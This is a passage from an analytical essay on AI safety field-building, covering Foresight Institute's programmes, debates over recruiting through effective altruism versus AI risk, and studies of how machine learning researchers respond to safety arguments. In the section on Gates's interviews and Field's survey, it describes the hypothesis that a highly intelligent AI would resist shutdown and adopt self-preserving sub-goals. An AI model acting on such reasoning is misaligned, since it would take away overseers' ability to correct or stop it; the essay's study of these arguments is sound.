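Three of Foresight's interviewees warned that meetings between the communities could widen the divide if technologists came to see concern about risk as an attempt to hinder progress. They recommended open communication, mutual respect and a search for common ground.

Linda Linsefors, an AI safety field-builder, objected in the comments on the post. Linsefors said that many people in the EA and existential-risk community, including Linsefors, wanted AI progress to slow down significantly, and that asking them to play this down would be "very bad". Linsefors was happy for everyone to assume good intentions, but thought it more valuable to discuss the disagreement than to look for common ground. The disagreement also appeared in the survey, where one respondent wanted Foresight to spend its efforts debunking existential-risk claims, especially those meant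 to restrict or slow technology. The author came to agree with Linsefors, replying that it was enough to assume good intentions, allow for disagreement and acknowledge the differences.

Bostrom's definition of differential technology development includes slowing down dangerous technologies as well as speeding up safe ones. Sandberg observes that speeding up safe technologies is probably easier to sell, because new funding excites researchers and threats to funding provoke them. An organiser could therefore avoid offence by talking only about acceleration, but a technologist who learned about the slowing down months later might reasonably feel misled. Hiding the disagreement would be a poor way to start, since trust is one of the main benefits Foresight expects from integration.

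A technical audience can also examine serious arguments for delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which a regulator limits how fast a technology of uncertain safety can scale up. Waiting is valuable because it gives people time to learn whether the technology is harmful. The model can also allow a harmful technology to become safe, at a rate that may fall as its scale grows, in which case waiting also gives people time to fix the problem. An engineer can dispute the assumption that harms get harder to fix at larger scales, which is a much better conversation than one about who is for or against progress.

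In AI, the people building the technology and the people worried about it are less clearly divided than they seemed in 2023. *Technology Speed Limits* describes the wish to buy time for safeguards as widespread among frontier AI labs. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation between labs and between countries to "pace" the AI frontier. Days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had given a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other, so the disagreement continues, but people on all sides now discuss it publicly.

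They also meet in person. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an annual conference in Berkeley that brings together a few hundred AI researchers, lab executives, safety activists, politicians and journalists. The Foresight Institute's chief executive attended in 2024, when there were 220 participants, and the institute's *November 2024 newsletter* described the aim as finding common ground. An activist and a lab executive can spend a weekend arguing there, then return to their own organisations, so they get regular contact without a merger.

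### What Foresight did next

The Foresight Institute had begun acting on its argument before it published the survey. Early in 2023, it invited effective altruists to that year's technical workshops and offered subsidised tickets to those who couldn't otherwise attend. It also timed two events to coincide with EA Global conferences: a day in San Francisco on hopeful futures for technology, and a workshop in Oxford on whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain in software.

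The Foresight Institute's programmes then grew. In a review of the year, it reported that it had supported sixty fellows in 2023 and held workshops of about fifty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders each. It also ran a fellowship for people working on scientific problems while minimising existential risks, for example through differential technology development. In August 2023 it launched AI safety grants. More than eighty people or teams applied in the first three months, and Foresight considered fifteen worth funding, more than its $1 million budget allowed.

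By 2026 Foresight was offering the communities nearly full integration, including shared workspaces. It planned to open hubs in San Francisco and Berlin early that year, and later added a partner hub in Cape Town. The hubs offer grants, desks, computing power and events. In an earlier version of the call for applications, Foresight put total funding at about $3 million a year and said it would accept applicants who wanted just the money only in exceptional cases. According to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the round that closed in October 2026 typically offered $30,000 to $100,000 per project. Past recipients include AI safety organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, and university scientists, such as those in the neuroscientist Ed Boyden's laboratory.

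The selection criteria include a project's impact on existential risks from AI, but not any connection with EA. Foresight is therefore bringing technologists into a community concerned with existential risk, much as Nash recommended, rather than into EA as a whole. The problem of focus remains, because the same call invites proposals on nanotechnology and on biostasis, the long-term preservation of living things in a halted state, and a biostasis project seems unlikely to do much to reduce AI risk.

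The programmes' effect is also hard to judge. The figures in Foresight's 2023 review are mostly counts of applicants, participants and grants. Boyden's laboratory and FAR AI might have done the same work with other funding, and the fact that both received grants doesn't mean they have ever spoken to each other. Foresight is unusually well placed to estimate the effect of bringing technologists and risk researchers together, because it has had to turn away applicants it considered deserving. It accepted 30% of applicants for the 2023 fellowship and expected to accept only 9% for 2024. It could compare the fellows' later work with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

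## The case for leading with the risk instead of effective altruism

Foresight's survey asked people in a single question whether they knew about EA, existential risk or longtermism. In 2023 Claire Zabel argued that recruiters should stop offering the three as a package. Zabel led the team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that funded the growth of the longtermist EA community, so this was criticism from someone who had helped pay for the existing approach. Zabel wrote the argument as a memo for a retreat in July 2022 and published it the next year as a personal hypothesis, not the funder's policy. It runs roughly like this:

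- Technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe, above all advanced AI, may arrive soon.
- Someone who believes that has enough reason to act, whatever they think of EA or longtermism.
- Opening with EA or longtermism loses some able people who would otherwise have worked on the risks.
- Recruiters should therefore lead with the risk more often.

Zabel proposed telling people that they and the people they love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology, and that trying to prevent this is noble. Zabel wanted only a medium-sized shift of effort toward this approach, for a few years, with recruitment through EA continuing. But Zabel doubted that anyone starting afresh would choose a philosophical movement as the main way to recruit people. Existing members probably overrate this route because it worked on them and most of their friends came the same way.

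### What someone has to believe

Zabel thought the risks looked much nearer than they had ten years earlier. AI had overtaken people at many more tasks, and more credible people were arguing that it was worth worrying about. COVID-19 had made a man-made pandemic easier to imagine and had shown respected institutions coping badly. By the time the memo was published, Zabel considered AI progress the most important of these changes, and that progress has sped up since.

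Many people still don't believe the danger is near. A commenter on a 2026 essay by Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, complained that half the potential audience for EA events thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is clearly overhyped. A pitch that leads with AI risk has little to offer the second half. An introduction to EA can still interest them, since someone who finds AI risk far-fetched may want to work on pandemics or global health.

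Belief in the danger is enough to motivate people only if they also care about others. Suppose an engineer's whole career would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The engineer's own chance of survival would improve by one in a million, which is too little to make anyone change jobs. But about eight billion people are alive, so the same career would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Zabel is therefore right that nobody needs longtermism to find the work worthwhile, because ordinary concern for living people is enough. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" means "community building"), Kuhan Jeyapragasan (2023) also worries that recruits without much altruism may realise how little one person can contribute and pursue their own goals some other way.

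Engineers already multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers of people. Someone who designs a dam has to care about a very unlikely failure because so many people live downstream. This habit is also typical of EA, so appealing to it might seem to bring back some of the EA frame, but engineers don't need philosophy to follow the reasoning.

Zabel had little evidence that the EA frame puts able people off, and mentioned only "hints" of it. Zabel had in mind people who mildly agree with EA's ideas but find them a bit too philosophical or utilitarian, and go and do something more exciting. Such people are hard to count because they don't complain. The best available check is to offer students both frames and see which one they choose.

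### What happened at MIT

Jeyapragasan ran the EA group at Stanford and then helped set up an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Over the academic year that ended in 2023, AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA programmes did, with similar levels of outreach, and the ratio was higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students who had excelled in international science competitions or had significant research experience joined the AI programmes, while very few such students joined the EA ones. Jeyapragasan reports roughly the same pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon University added that AI safety events and EA events there mostly drew different people, which suggests that the AI groups were reaching new students.

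Applying to a programme doesn't mean a student will go on to work on existential risk. If 100 students apply to the EA programme and 500 to the AI safety programme, the AI safety programme will produce more people who work on existential risk as long as its applicants are more than a fifth as likely to do so. Their rate could be lower than that. Jeyapragasan acknowledges that strong ethical commitments may matter more for lasting career changes than excitement about AI, and the groups were too new for anyone to know.

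The programmes differed in more than their opening message. An AI safety course teaches skills that a computer science student may want anyway, and some of the activities Jeyapragasan helped with were technical bootcamps. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that academic year, so almost anything with "AI" in its name had an advantage. The publicity also weakens the case that the groups made a difference, because a student who was already reading about AI risk in the newspapers might have found the field without them.

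Jessica McCurdy, who worked on university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), doubted that the successful AI groups' results would carry over to an ordinary campus. *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023; "AIS" is AI safety), McCurdy's companion piece to Jeyapragasan's, points out that these groups were about a year old, at top universities, very well funded and run by unusually talented organisers.

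The comparison also isn't quite a test of Zabel's proposal, because Zabel wanted to lead with existential risk in general and the MIT groups led with AI safety. Jeyapragasan found graduate students and professors much more willing to engage with AI safety groups than with groups focused on either EA or existential risk. If that holds elsewhere, Zabel's broad framing may have some of the same trouble engaging experts as EA does, because they want to discuss a subject they know something about. Zabel favoured some recruiting for single causes, but thought a broader label helped to introduce ideas such as the difference between an existential risk and a lesser catastrophe. A student choosing a career may need that distinction, but a ventilation engineer who has agreed to test a filter probably doesn't.

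### How people came to the work

The main evidence against leading with the risk is that many of the people already working on these risks came in through EA. Zabel called this the strongest counterargument. Zabel knew of relatively few people working full time on AI or biosecurity who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, though this seemed less true by 2023.

Open Philanthropy studied the question in an invitation-only survey between September and November 2020. According to Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, most invitations went to people the funder or its advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers. At most 217 people answered any one question. Respondents described how they had come to longtermist work and what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose's team then divided the credit among these influences. One calculation covered 34 organisations,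 authors, groups and other items connected with EA or neighbouring communities. Another, based on a question about the few largest influences on each person, also counted conversations with particular people.

| Influence | Share of credit among the 34 items | Share when particular people also count |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Particular people | not counted | about 30% |
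| Books, posts and other content | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

The influences that did well on every measure included 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university EA groups, and the writings of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about global poverty helped inspire EA. University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of it. Rob Gledhill, then at CEA, reports in *Why EA Community building* (2023) that 42% of respondents mentioned a local group.

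There is some evidence against the claim that the EA frame scares off engineers and scientists. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 68% of respondents had studied a STEM subject, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. However, Rose warns that the data are mostly about success stories, and that anyone wholly repelled by EA wouldn't have been in the sample.

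The sample is also partly circular, so EA was bound to do well. A funder with close ties to EA invited people it knew, who were much more engaged with EA than respondents to the movement's general survey, and asked them about a list of influences drawn from EA and its neighbours. Most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018, when hardly anyone was running the kind of AI safety group that later did so well at MIT. The survey shows that EA could bring technical people into the work in those years, but not how many more would have come if someone had offered them another way in.

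The survey may also help explain the MIT result. Rose found that the impact of EA groups was very uneven even among top universities, and suggested that there might be room for much more at MIT and Princeton. MIT undergraduates were nonetheless about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to be among the respondents. If EA organising at MIT was weak and the students were unusually receptive, a good AI safety group could easily have outperformed the EA group there.

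Open Philanthropy later ran another survey, which it hadn't released when McCurdy (2024) described it to an EA conference in *Rekindling the Fire*. It asked people in careers the funder considered high-impact to name the four things that had mattered most to their trajectories, and university groups came top. McCurdy said many of these were EA groups but some weren't, so the result supports student groups in general more than it supports EA. McCurdy also cited the 2022 EA Survey, in which 36.8% said a group had helped them get involved in EA, but this is little evidence of whether EA is the best route to anything else.

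In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at AI companies, research groups and funders, and 19 replied. A majority thought most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. But a majority of those who answered another question thought that engaging with EA generally improves people's safety work, through clearer thinking, more sensible priorities and a willingness to take risks seriously. Some also said it could steer promising researchers into abstract, unproductive projects. Justen and colleagues caution that CEA was less likely to know experts with a low opinion of EA. Taken at face value, the answers suggest leading with the risk and teaching the useful habits of thought later, without the EA label.

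### If priorities change

A commenter on Zabel's post suggested that effective altruists might have taken much longer to notice AI if, in the early 2010s, they had stopped explaining general principles and recruited for whatever cause looked best at the time. People who join to work out how to do the most good are supposed to change course when the evidence changes, a commitment that people who join to stop an AI catastrophe haven't made.

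Zabel anticipated this kind of objection and doubted that concern about transformative technology would soon stop being plausible. That addresses the possibility that existing concerns will fade, but new ones can also arise alongside them. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, wants more people to work on the welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups, and the use of AI for persuasion. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) AI safety fellowships produce new researchers every year, but MacAskill says some of these other subjects have almost no people entering them. He thinks they suit people with EA habits because the work requires changing one's mind quickly.

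The objection is strongest for generalists and students, who can switch from one risk to another. An expert in aerosol physics will be useful against airborne disease but not much use against AI coups, whichever pitch they heard, so recruiters lose little flexibility by approaching that expert about a single risk.

Values may matter even if priorities don't change. Zabel suggests, for example, that protecting the wellbeing of digital minds might one day conflict with reducing the risk that AI systems escape human control. People who joined only to keep humanity alive would have no particular reason to care about those minds. Gledhill wants people with EA values among the decision-makers when AI reaches a critical stage, partly because effective altruists have thought hard about which disasters humanity could recover from. How much a safety organisation should screen applicants for shared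 values is a hiring question, and the answer could be different for a chief executive than for a security engineer.

MacAskill reports a stronger claim from colleagues, that people with an EA outlook tend to be far more effective even within AI safety. The public evidence is a list of prominent researchers who have posted or commented on the EA Forum, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger. MacAskill says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. The list is impressive, but commenting on a forum is weak evidence of an EA outlook. The field's founders also came mostly from EA circles because few other people were interested, and early members had years to become prominent. A fair comparison would take people of similar ability who entered the field at the same time by different routes, and nobody seems to have made one.

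### Recruits who end up building AI

Outreach about AI risk can also backfire by drawing talented people into building more capable AI. A student may join a safety group, learn machine learning, fail to find one of the scarce safety jobs, and accept an offer from a company racing to build the most powerful system. Commenters on Jeyapragasan's post knew people who had done this, and recent graduates who were applying for both safety and capabilities jobs. One commenter had heard participants in a well-known safety fellowship joke about having to work on capabilities if they couldn't find a safety job. Jeyapragasan thinks that writing and recruitment inspired by AI safety significantly sped up AI in the past, perhaps by more than it helped safety.

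Whether this makes outreach harmful depends on how many recruits go each way and how much harm a capabilities researcher does. Suppose one extra safety researcher does 1 unit of good and one extra capabilities researcher does *h* units of harm. If a share *p* of recruits go into capabilities and the rest into safety, the programme does more good than harm when 1 − *p* is greater than *h* × *p*. If *h* is 1, it breaks even when half its recruits go into capabilities, and if *h* is 5, when one in six do.

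Jeyapragasan guessed that outreach could produce more than ten typical capabilities researchers for every safety researcher and still be worthwhile, which means that *h* is below about 0.1. The reasoning was that AI already had so much money and attention that one more ordinary researcher would hardly speed it up. One commenter estimated that safety groups were actually producing one capabilities researcher for every 10 to 50 safety researchers, but didn't really trust the numbers. Another would have been surprised by such a good ratio. If *h* is as low as Jeyapragasan thinks, the groups do more good than harm on either commenter's view, so the important disagreement is about *h*. The guess covers only typical researchers, though, and one exceptional researcher who finds a faster way to train AI could outweigh many ordinary ones.

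Only people who wouldn't have gone into AI without the outreach should count against it. McCurdy lists the danger of drawing people into capabilities work as a reason to be wary of AI safety groups, but notes that market forces do far more than student clubs to advance AI. An EA group carries the same risk, and could be worse per recruit, since it may introduce AI to a philosophy student who would never have considered it. Established machine learning engineers, whom this kind of outreach most often overlooks, are the least worrying audience because they already build AI. Persuading one of them to take safety seriously can't add a capabilities researcher, though it might lead a conscientious one to quit and be replaced by somebody less careful.

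### McCurdy's case for keeping EA groups

McCurdy wrote for student organisers who already thought AI might be the most important problem and wondered whether to leave their EA groups for AI safety ones. McCurdy considered both valuable but deliberately emphasised the reasons to stay. One was personal fit, because an AI safety organiser needs to know the subject well enough to talk to professors, and a clumsy one could damage the field's credibility with them. Another was that EA groups also send people into AI safety, so an excellent EA group may produce more safety researchers than a mediocre AI safety group.

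McCurdy also worried that AI groups would completely replace EA groups, just as general EA groups had replaced the separate student groups that promoted 80,000 Hours and the charitable-giving pledge. EA groups had shown that they could last, and had a decent record of finding people who think carefully about problems. McCurdy proposed that the 5 to 15 universities strongest in AI should have both kinds of group, with the EA group as a place to reconsider which causes matter.

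The claim about careful thinking is open to dispute. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia University's EA group describes going to a retreat as a first-year student, hearing almost everyone call AI safety the top cause, and coming home a convert. The same student later facilitated an introductory course and, at the end, asked five people which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. The student pushed those two towards conferences and advanced courses, and never followed up with the three who had named climate change or global health.

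This account is admittedly angry and covers only one campus, but it fits Zabel's point about honesty. Zabel felt uneasy about inviting people to an open-ended inquiry into doing good while expecting them to reach a particular answer. An organiser who wants safety researchers can avoid this problem by advertising an AI safety course.

McCurdy has offered further evidence since 2023, reporting in recent comments on the EA Forum that a former co-organiser counted 15 members of their old university group now working on catastrophic risks, some of them influential in American AI policy. McCurdy admits the group isn't typical. The count also comes without the group's total membership, and there is no way of knowing how many of the 15 would have ended up in this work anyway.

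In an aside in a 2023 piece, McCurdy worked backwards from the people AI safety needed, and undergraduate social groups didn't appear to be the way to find most of them. Senior researchers would come from doctoral programmes, workplace groups and direct approaches to academics. The experts whom Justen and colleagues surveyed most wanted more information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. The debate over which student group to run on campus has little bearing on reaching experienced security specialists.

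### A movement of its own

MacAskill, who had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, was the first to reply to the Columbia student. His main suggestion was that AI safety was now big enough that it "should have its own movement, separate from EA". He feared that otherwise AI safety would end up "eating EA", and that the question of how to do the most good would have only one acceptable answer.

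A month later, Tom Barnes's *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023) proposed that the two should grow into new fields instead of into each other, with AI safety expanding among machine learning researchers and EA into other causes. Global health already works this way. By one commenter's rough figures, EA spent about $400 million on it in 2021, around 0.6% of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health worldwide. Someone can spend a whole career fighting malaria without meeting an effective altruist. AI safety, by contrast, grew up largely inside EA and its neighbouring communities, and had no large field of its own to join.

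Both sides could gain from the separation. A commenter described meeting someone who cared about AI safety but did not know EA conferences covered it until a friend suggested going. Gledhill thought important work might go better if effective altruists were a large minority instead of an overwhelming majority, because some processes relied too much on trust and people who identified with EA might not take outsiders' ideas seriously enough. Experts surveyed by Justen and colleagues mostly favoured separate student groups at the top 20 universities but were unsure about the top 100, where there might not be enough good organisers for two groups.

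One person replied to MacAskill that people like them had come to prioritise AI safety through EA principles, and that pushing their work outside EA would betray those principles. They thought EA had spotted the danger early and should take the credit, and that a better remedy for the movement's loss of breadth was to reinvest in the basic ideas.

Separate conferences and student groups for existential risk could give both sides most of what they want. People could still belong to both communities, and engineers who would never attend an EA event would have somewhere to go. But EA would lose some of its most energetic members and have to explain what it is still for.

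### What EA organisations and funders did

By October 2025, MacAskill described AI safety as a field with its own institutions and momentum, and reported that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses. He no longer focused mainly on separation, and wanted EA to make the transition to a world with AGI one of its central subjects, including neglected questions that AI safety groups leave out, while keeping its older causes.

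Funding had moved in the direction Zabel wanted. Zabel's old team at Open Philanthropy had changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. In 2026 a member of the team wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team was now mostly focused on AI. Its grantees included BlueDot Impact, the research fellowship MATS, 80,000 Hours and university groups, but also CEA, so the funder hadn't abandoned EA. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on AGI. A commenter on Reardon's essay wrote that the research organisation Forethought, which had once funded doctoral students to study how best to use scarce resources, now concentrated on the arrival of superintelligent AI.

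CEA continued to build EA itself. Robinson and Howie's *Stewardship* sets out its strategy for 2025–26. McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, describes the aim as moderate, sustainable expansion alongside efforts to improve EA's brand and diversify its funding. CEA also decided to end the non-financial support that came with its community-building grants. McCurdy defended this decision but admitted that "something real is being lost".

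People disagree about how badly the other causes have suffered. The commenter who described Forethought's change also wrote that funding for work outside AI had dried up. Another commenter replied with figures, including an extra $175 million from Coefficient Giving for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2026, on top of an existing $100 million. The first commenter then admitted overstating the point. Their real complaint was that effective altruists who work on something other than AI find less and less to do at EA conferences, which can be true even if global health charities are well funded.

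Reardon thinks the change went further than anyone planned. Reardon considers presenting AI safety as a professional field with no particular ideology a worthwhile experiment until FTX collapsed and that approach became "the only lifeboat in a storm". Organisations moved away from the EA label when it was in disgrace and AI was advancing quickly, so the growth of AI safety groups since then can't be attributed to a better opening message. Reardon still regards EA's habit of reasoning from first principles as the best training for leaders, and in early 2026 was looking for a co-founder to help revive in-person EA groups.

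## Which arguments and materials persuade technical people

An organiser who leads with AI risk could describe it as a threat of human extinction or as a technical fault in systems that nobody fully understands. Since 2022 a handful of people have tried to find out which works better on machine learning researchers by interviewing them, giving them readings and surveying them. Almost all the evidence comes from that one profession, so it is weak evidence about what would persuade physicists or ventilation engineers.

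### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to Gates's web page *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. Gates sent cold emails and paid those who agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes (Gates 2022, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*). Most of the group were male, half were 30 or under, 38 were doctoral students, and only three were full professors.

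Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs, and then put two arguments to each person. The first was about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. For example, an AI chief executive might be told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn those instructions into a mathematical goal, so a highly intelligent system might pursue something slightly different from what its designers meant, which would be dangerous. The second argument, about control, was that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to stop people from shutting it down, because it can't achieve any goal once it is switched off.

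Researchers were divided on both the alignment argument and the control argument. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation. Those who rejected it often expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development or catch it in testing before release. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and others thought alignment didn't need to be perfect. The most common objections to the control argument were that designers wouldn't give a system a goal that created such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen of the 97 researchers were more worried about people misusing AI.

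Three-quarters said at some point that AI able to do all human jobs would arrive eventually, and those who believed this were more likely to accept the arguments. Opinions could shift within an hour, though. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that such AI wouldn't happen also gave a date for it, and in the cases Gates's team checked, they apparently gave the date later in the conversation.

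Of the 55 interviewees who answered when Gates asked whether they would work on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The share would probably have been lower among all 97 interviewees, because Gates asked only some of them and tended to skip people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. People who declined often said that the problem wasn't theirs to solve, or asked for examples of it in existing systems.

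### What the interviews changed

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half (51%, or roughly 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (roughly 12 people) said it had led them to do something new at work. At an hour per interview, a dozen changes in behaviour would be a very good rate for outreach. An organisation called Arkose later grew out of this work.

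But Gates had no comparison group of similar researchers who answered the same kinds of questions over the same months without being interviewed. Much happened in AI during that time, including the April 2022 release of the image generator DALL·E 2, which may have changed many minds by itself. The follow-up did ask whether the *interview* had caused the change, but to answer, researchers would have had to work out what they would be thinking without it. People aren't good at this, and they may overstate the influence of a friendly interviewer who paid them. A "lasting effect" could also have been in either direction, since someone who found the arguments weak and became more sceptical could truthfully answer yes.

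A better test would have been to draw twice as many names from the conference lists, invite a random half to an interview, and later ask everyone about their beliefs and recent work. If 15% of the interviewed group and 10% of the uninvited half had started something related to safety, the interviews would account for only about a third of the interviewed group's new activity.

Polite interest during a conversation seems to be a poor guide to what somebody will do. Oddly, none of the people who reported a new action had told Gates during the interview that they were interested in alignment research, though some may never have been asked. People who said before the call ended that they had changed their mind about something were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

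Gates also thought the interviewer mattered, and compared the conversations to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are. Being friendly, knowing the subject and holding a Stanford position probably all helped. Gates worried that young effective altruists sometimes treat established researchers as if they were young and easily influenced, when these researchers have worked-out views of the world and need a real dialogue to revise them.

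### Eight readings

An interview takes an hour of a skilled person's time, whereas anyone can forward an essay. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, therefore ran a small pilot with about 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three machine learning conferences. Everyone went through the same eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Taking the three ratings together, the order from best to worst was:

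1. *More Is Different for AI*, the opening posts of a series by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt.
2. Gates's own talk about the interviews.
3. An essay by Sam Bowman, a language-technology researcher, asking colleagues to engage with safety.
4. A short piece by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, on common arguments about alignment.
5. An essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.
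6. A talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano surveying work in the field.
7. An essay by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, on why alignment could be hard.
8. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from AI systems that seek power.

The bottom three are favourites among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns think highly of them too. In their written comments, the researchers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical primers and lists of problems that a machine learning researcher could start on immediately.

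The differences between neighbours on the list mean little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one reader of the study calculated that a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is more reliable, but it has several possible causes. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, with Carlsmith and Cotra straight after Steinhardt, so the comparison may have hurt them. The authors' names were also visible. A researcher may call an argument "speculative" if a philosopher wrote it but thought-provoking if a professor in the field did, and nobody has tested this by swapping the names.

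A more serious problem is that the pilot measured popularity, not whether a piece changed anyone's view of existential risk, so a good essay on an unrelated subject could in principle have won. Steinhardt's posts are mainly about how AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and they mention danger only briefly. They may have succeeded partly because they contain less to object to.

Gates's talk *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022) came second in the ratings, even though Gates tells the audience early on that the subject is really risk from advanced AI and covers existential risk explicitly. This result counts against the conclusion that researchers won't listen to talk of extinction. A likely explanation is that Gates reports what other machine learning researchers think, including their objections, so listeners hear their own doubts taken seriously. The raters may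 also have been generous because they knew that Gates was running the study and hadn't yet paid them. Gates doubted that this mattered much, because they criticised the other material freely and their comments on the talk were much like their comments on the rest.

### Talking to academics

Marius Hobbhahn reached similar conclusions as a doctoral student in Germany, by talking to people in corridors, at poster sessions and after lectures. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), he estimates that he had 100 to 200 conversations, depending on what counts as one, mostly with doctoral students. This is one person's experience, without a questionnaire or follow-up, and he was improving his pitch throughout. It is valuable mainly because he describes what went wrong as well as what worked.

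People were less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously when he opened with extinction. He sympathises, because he has similar doubts when he hears that fertiliser or nuclear power plants will end civilisation and can't think how. People who haven't heard of a mechanism tend to assume that the speaker wants attention. Opening with a technical problem worked better, such as the fact that nobody can see why a neural network gives the answers it does, which becomes a problem if the network is powerful and controls something important. He found it easier to mention extinction only if somebody asked.

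He also stopped trying to persuade people to work on safety. By that standard, nearly all his early conversations had failed. Later he tried only to explain why some researchers worry, and then suggested work close to what the listener already did. For example, someone who trains systems by reward might study how to design rewards that capture what people want, and someone who works on neural networks might study how to interpret them. Both he and his listeners enjoyed these conversations more.

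Even so, those who agreed that the problem was very serious rarely changed what they did. In a later comment, after speaking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, Hobbhahn guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed their actions. Gates's figure of 15% is similar, but the two audiences are very different, and "a new action at work" could be as small as reading a paper.

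Hobbhahn's experience doesn't entirely match the pilot results. He found that detailed arguments like Cotra's were usually well received, but in the pilot her essay ranked seventh of eight. Perhaps the argument works better in conversation, where a listener can question a doubtful step before hearing the rest.

As a student in Tübingen, Hobbhahn found senior people the most dismissive, but he had spoken to only a handful of professors. He suggests this was because their standing depends on their current research, they had little reason to defer to a student, and they had watched earlier waves of AI hype collapse. Other data are mixed. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which uses a large 2022 survey of AI researchers, shows more concern among those with five years' experience or less. In Gates's interviews, age made little difference, and researchers with more influential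 publications or posts at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more sympathetic. Gates's team examined many such relationships without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some will be flukes. Hobbhahn's few conversations are not a good enough reason for organisers to give up on professors.

### Whether knowing the arguments makes people worry

If researchers dismiss the risk because they have never met a good version of the argument, better explanations should help. Field (2025) set out to test this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had been on the same Cambridge fellowship.

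Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of the safety idea *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. This is the claim that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and it is the theory behind the control argument that Gates put to people in 2022. For *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had never heard of the idea or knew only the name.

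People who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with these ideas than from real disagreement.

The data don't establish that familiarity with safety concepts makes people take catastrophic risks more seriously. People who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature, so the influence could run the other way. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Safety researchers alone could account for much of that correlation. They scored 1.57 out of 5 on the belief, while academics scored 3.27. If they also rated their familiarity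 about two points higher than everyone else on its five-point scale, the gap between the groups would produce most of the correlation, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91% of respondents.

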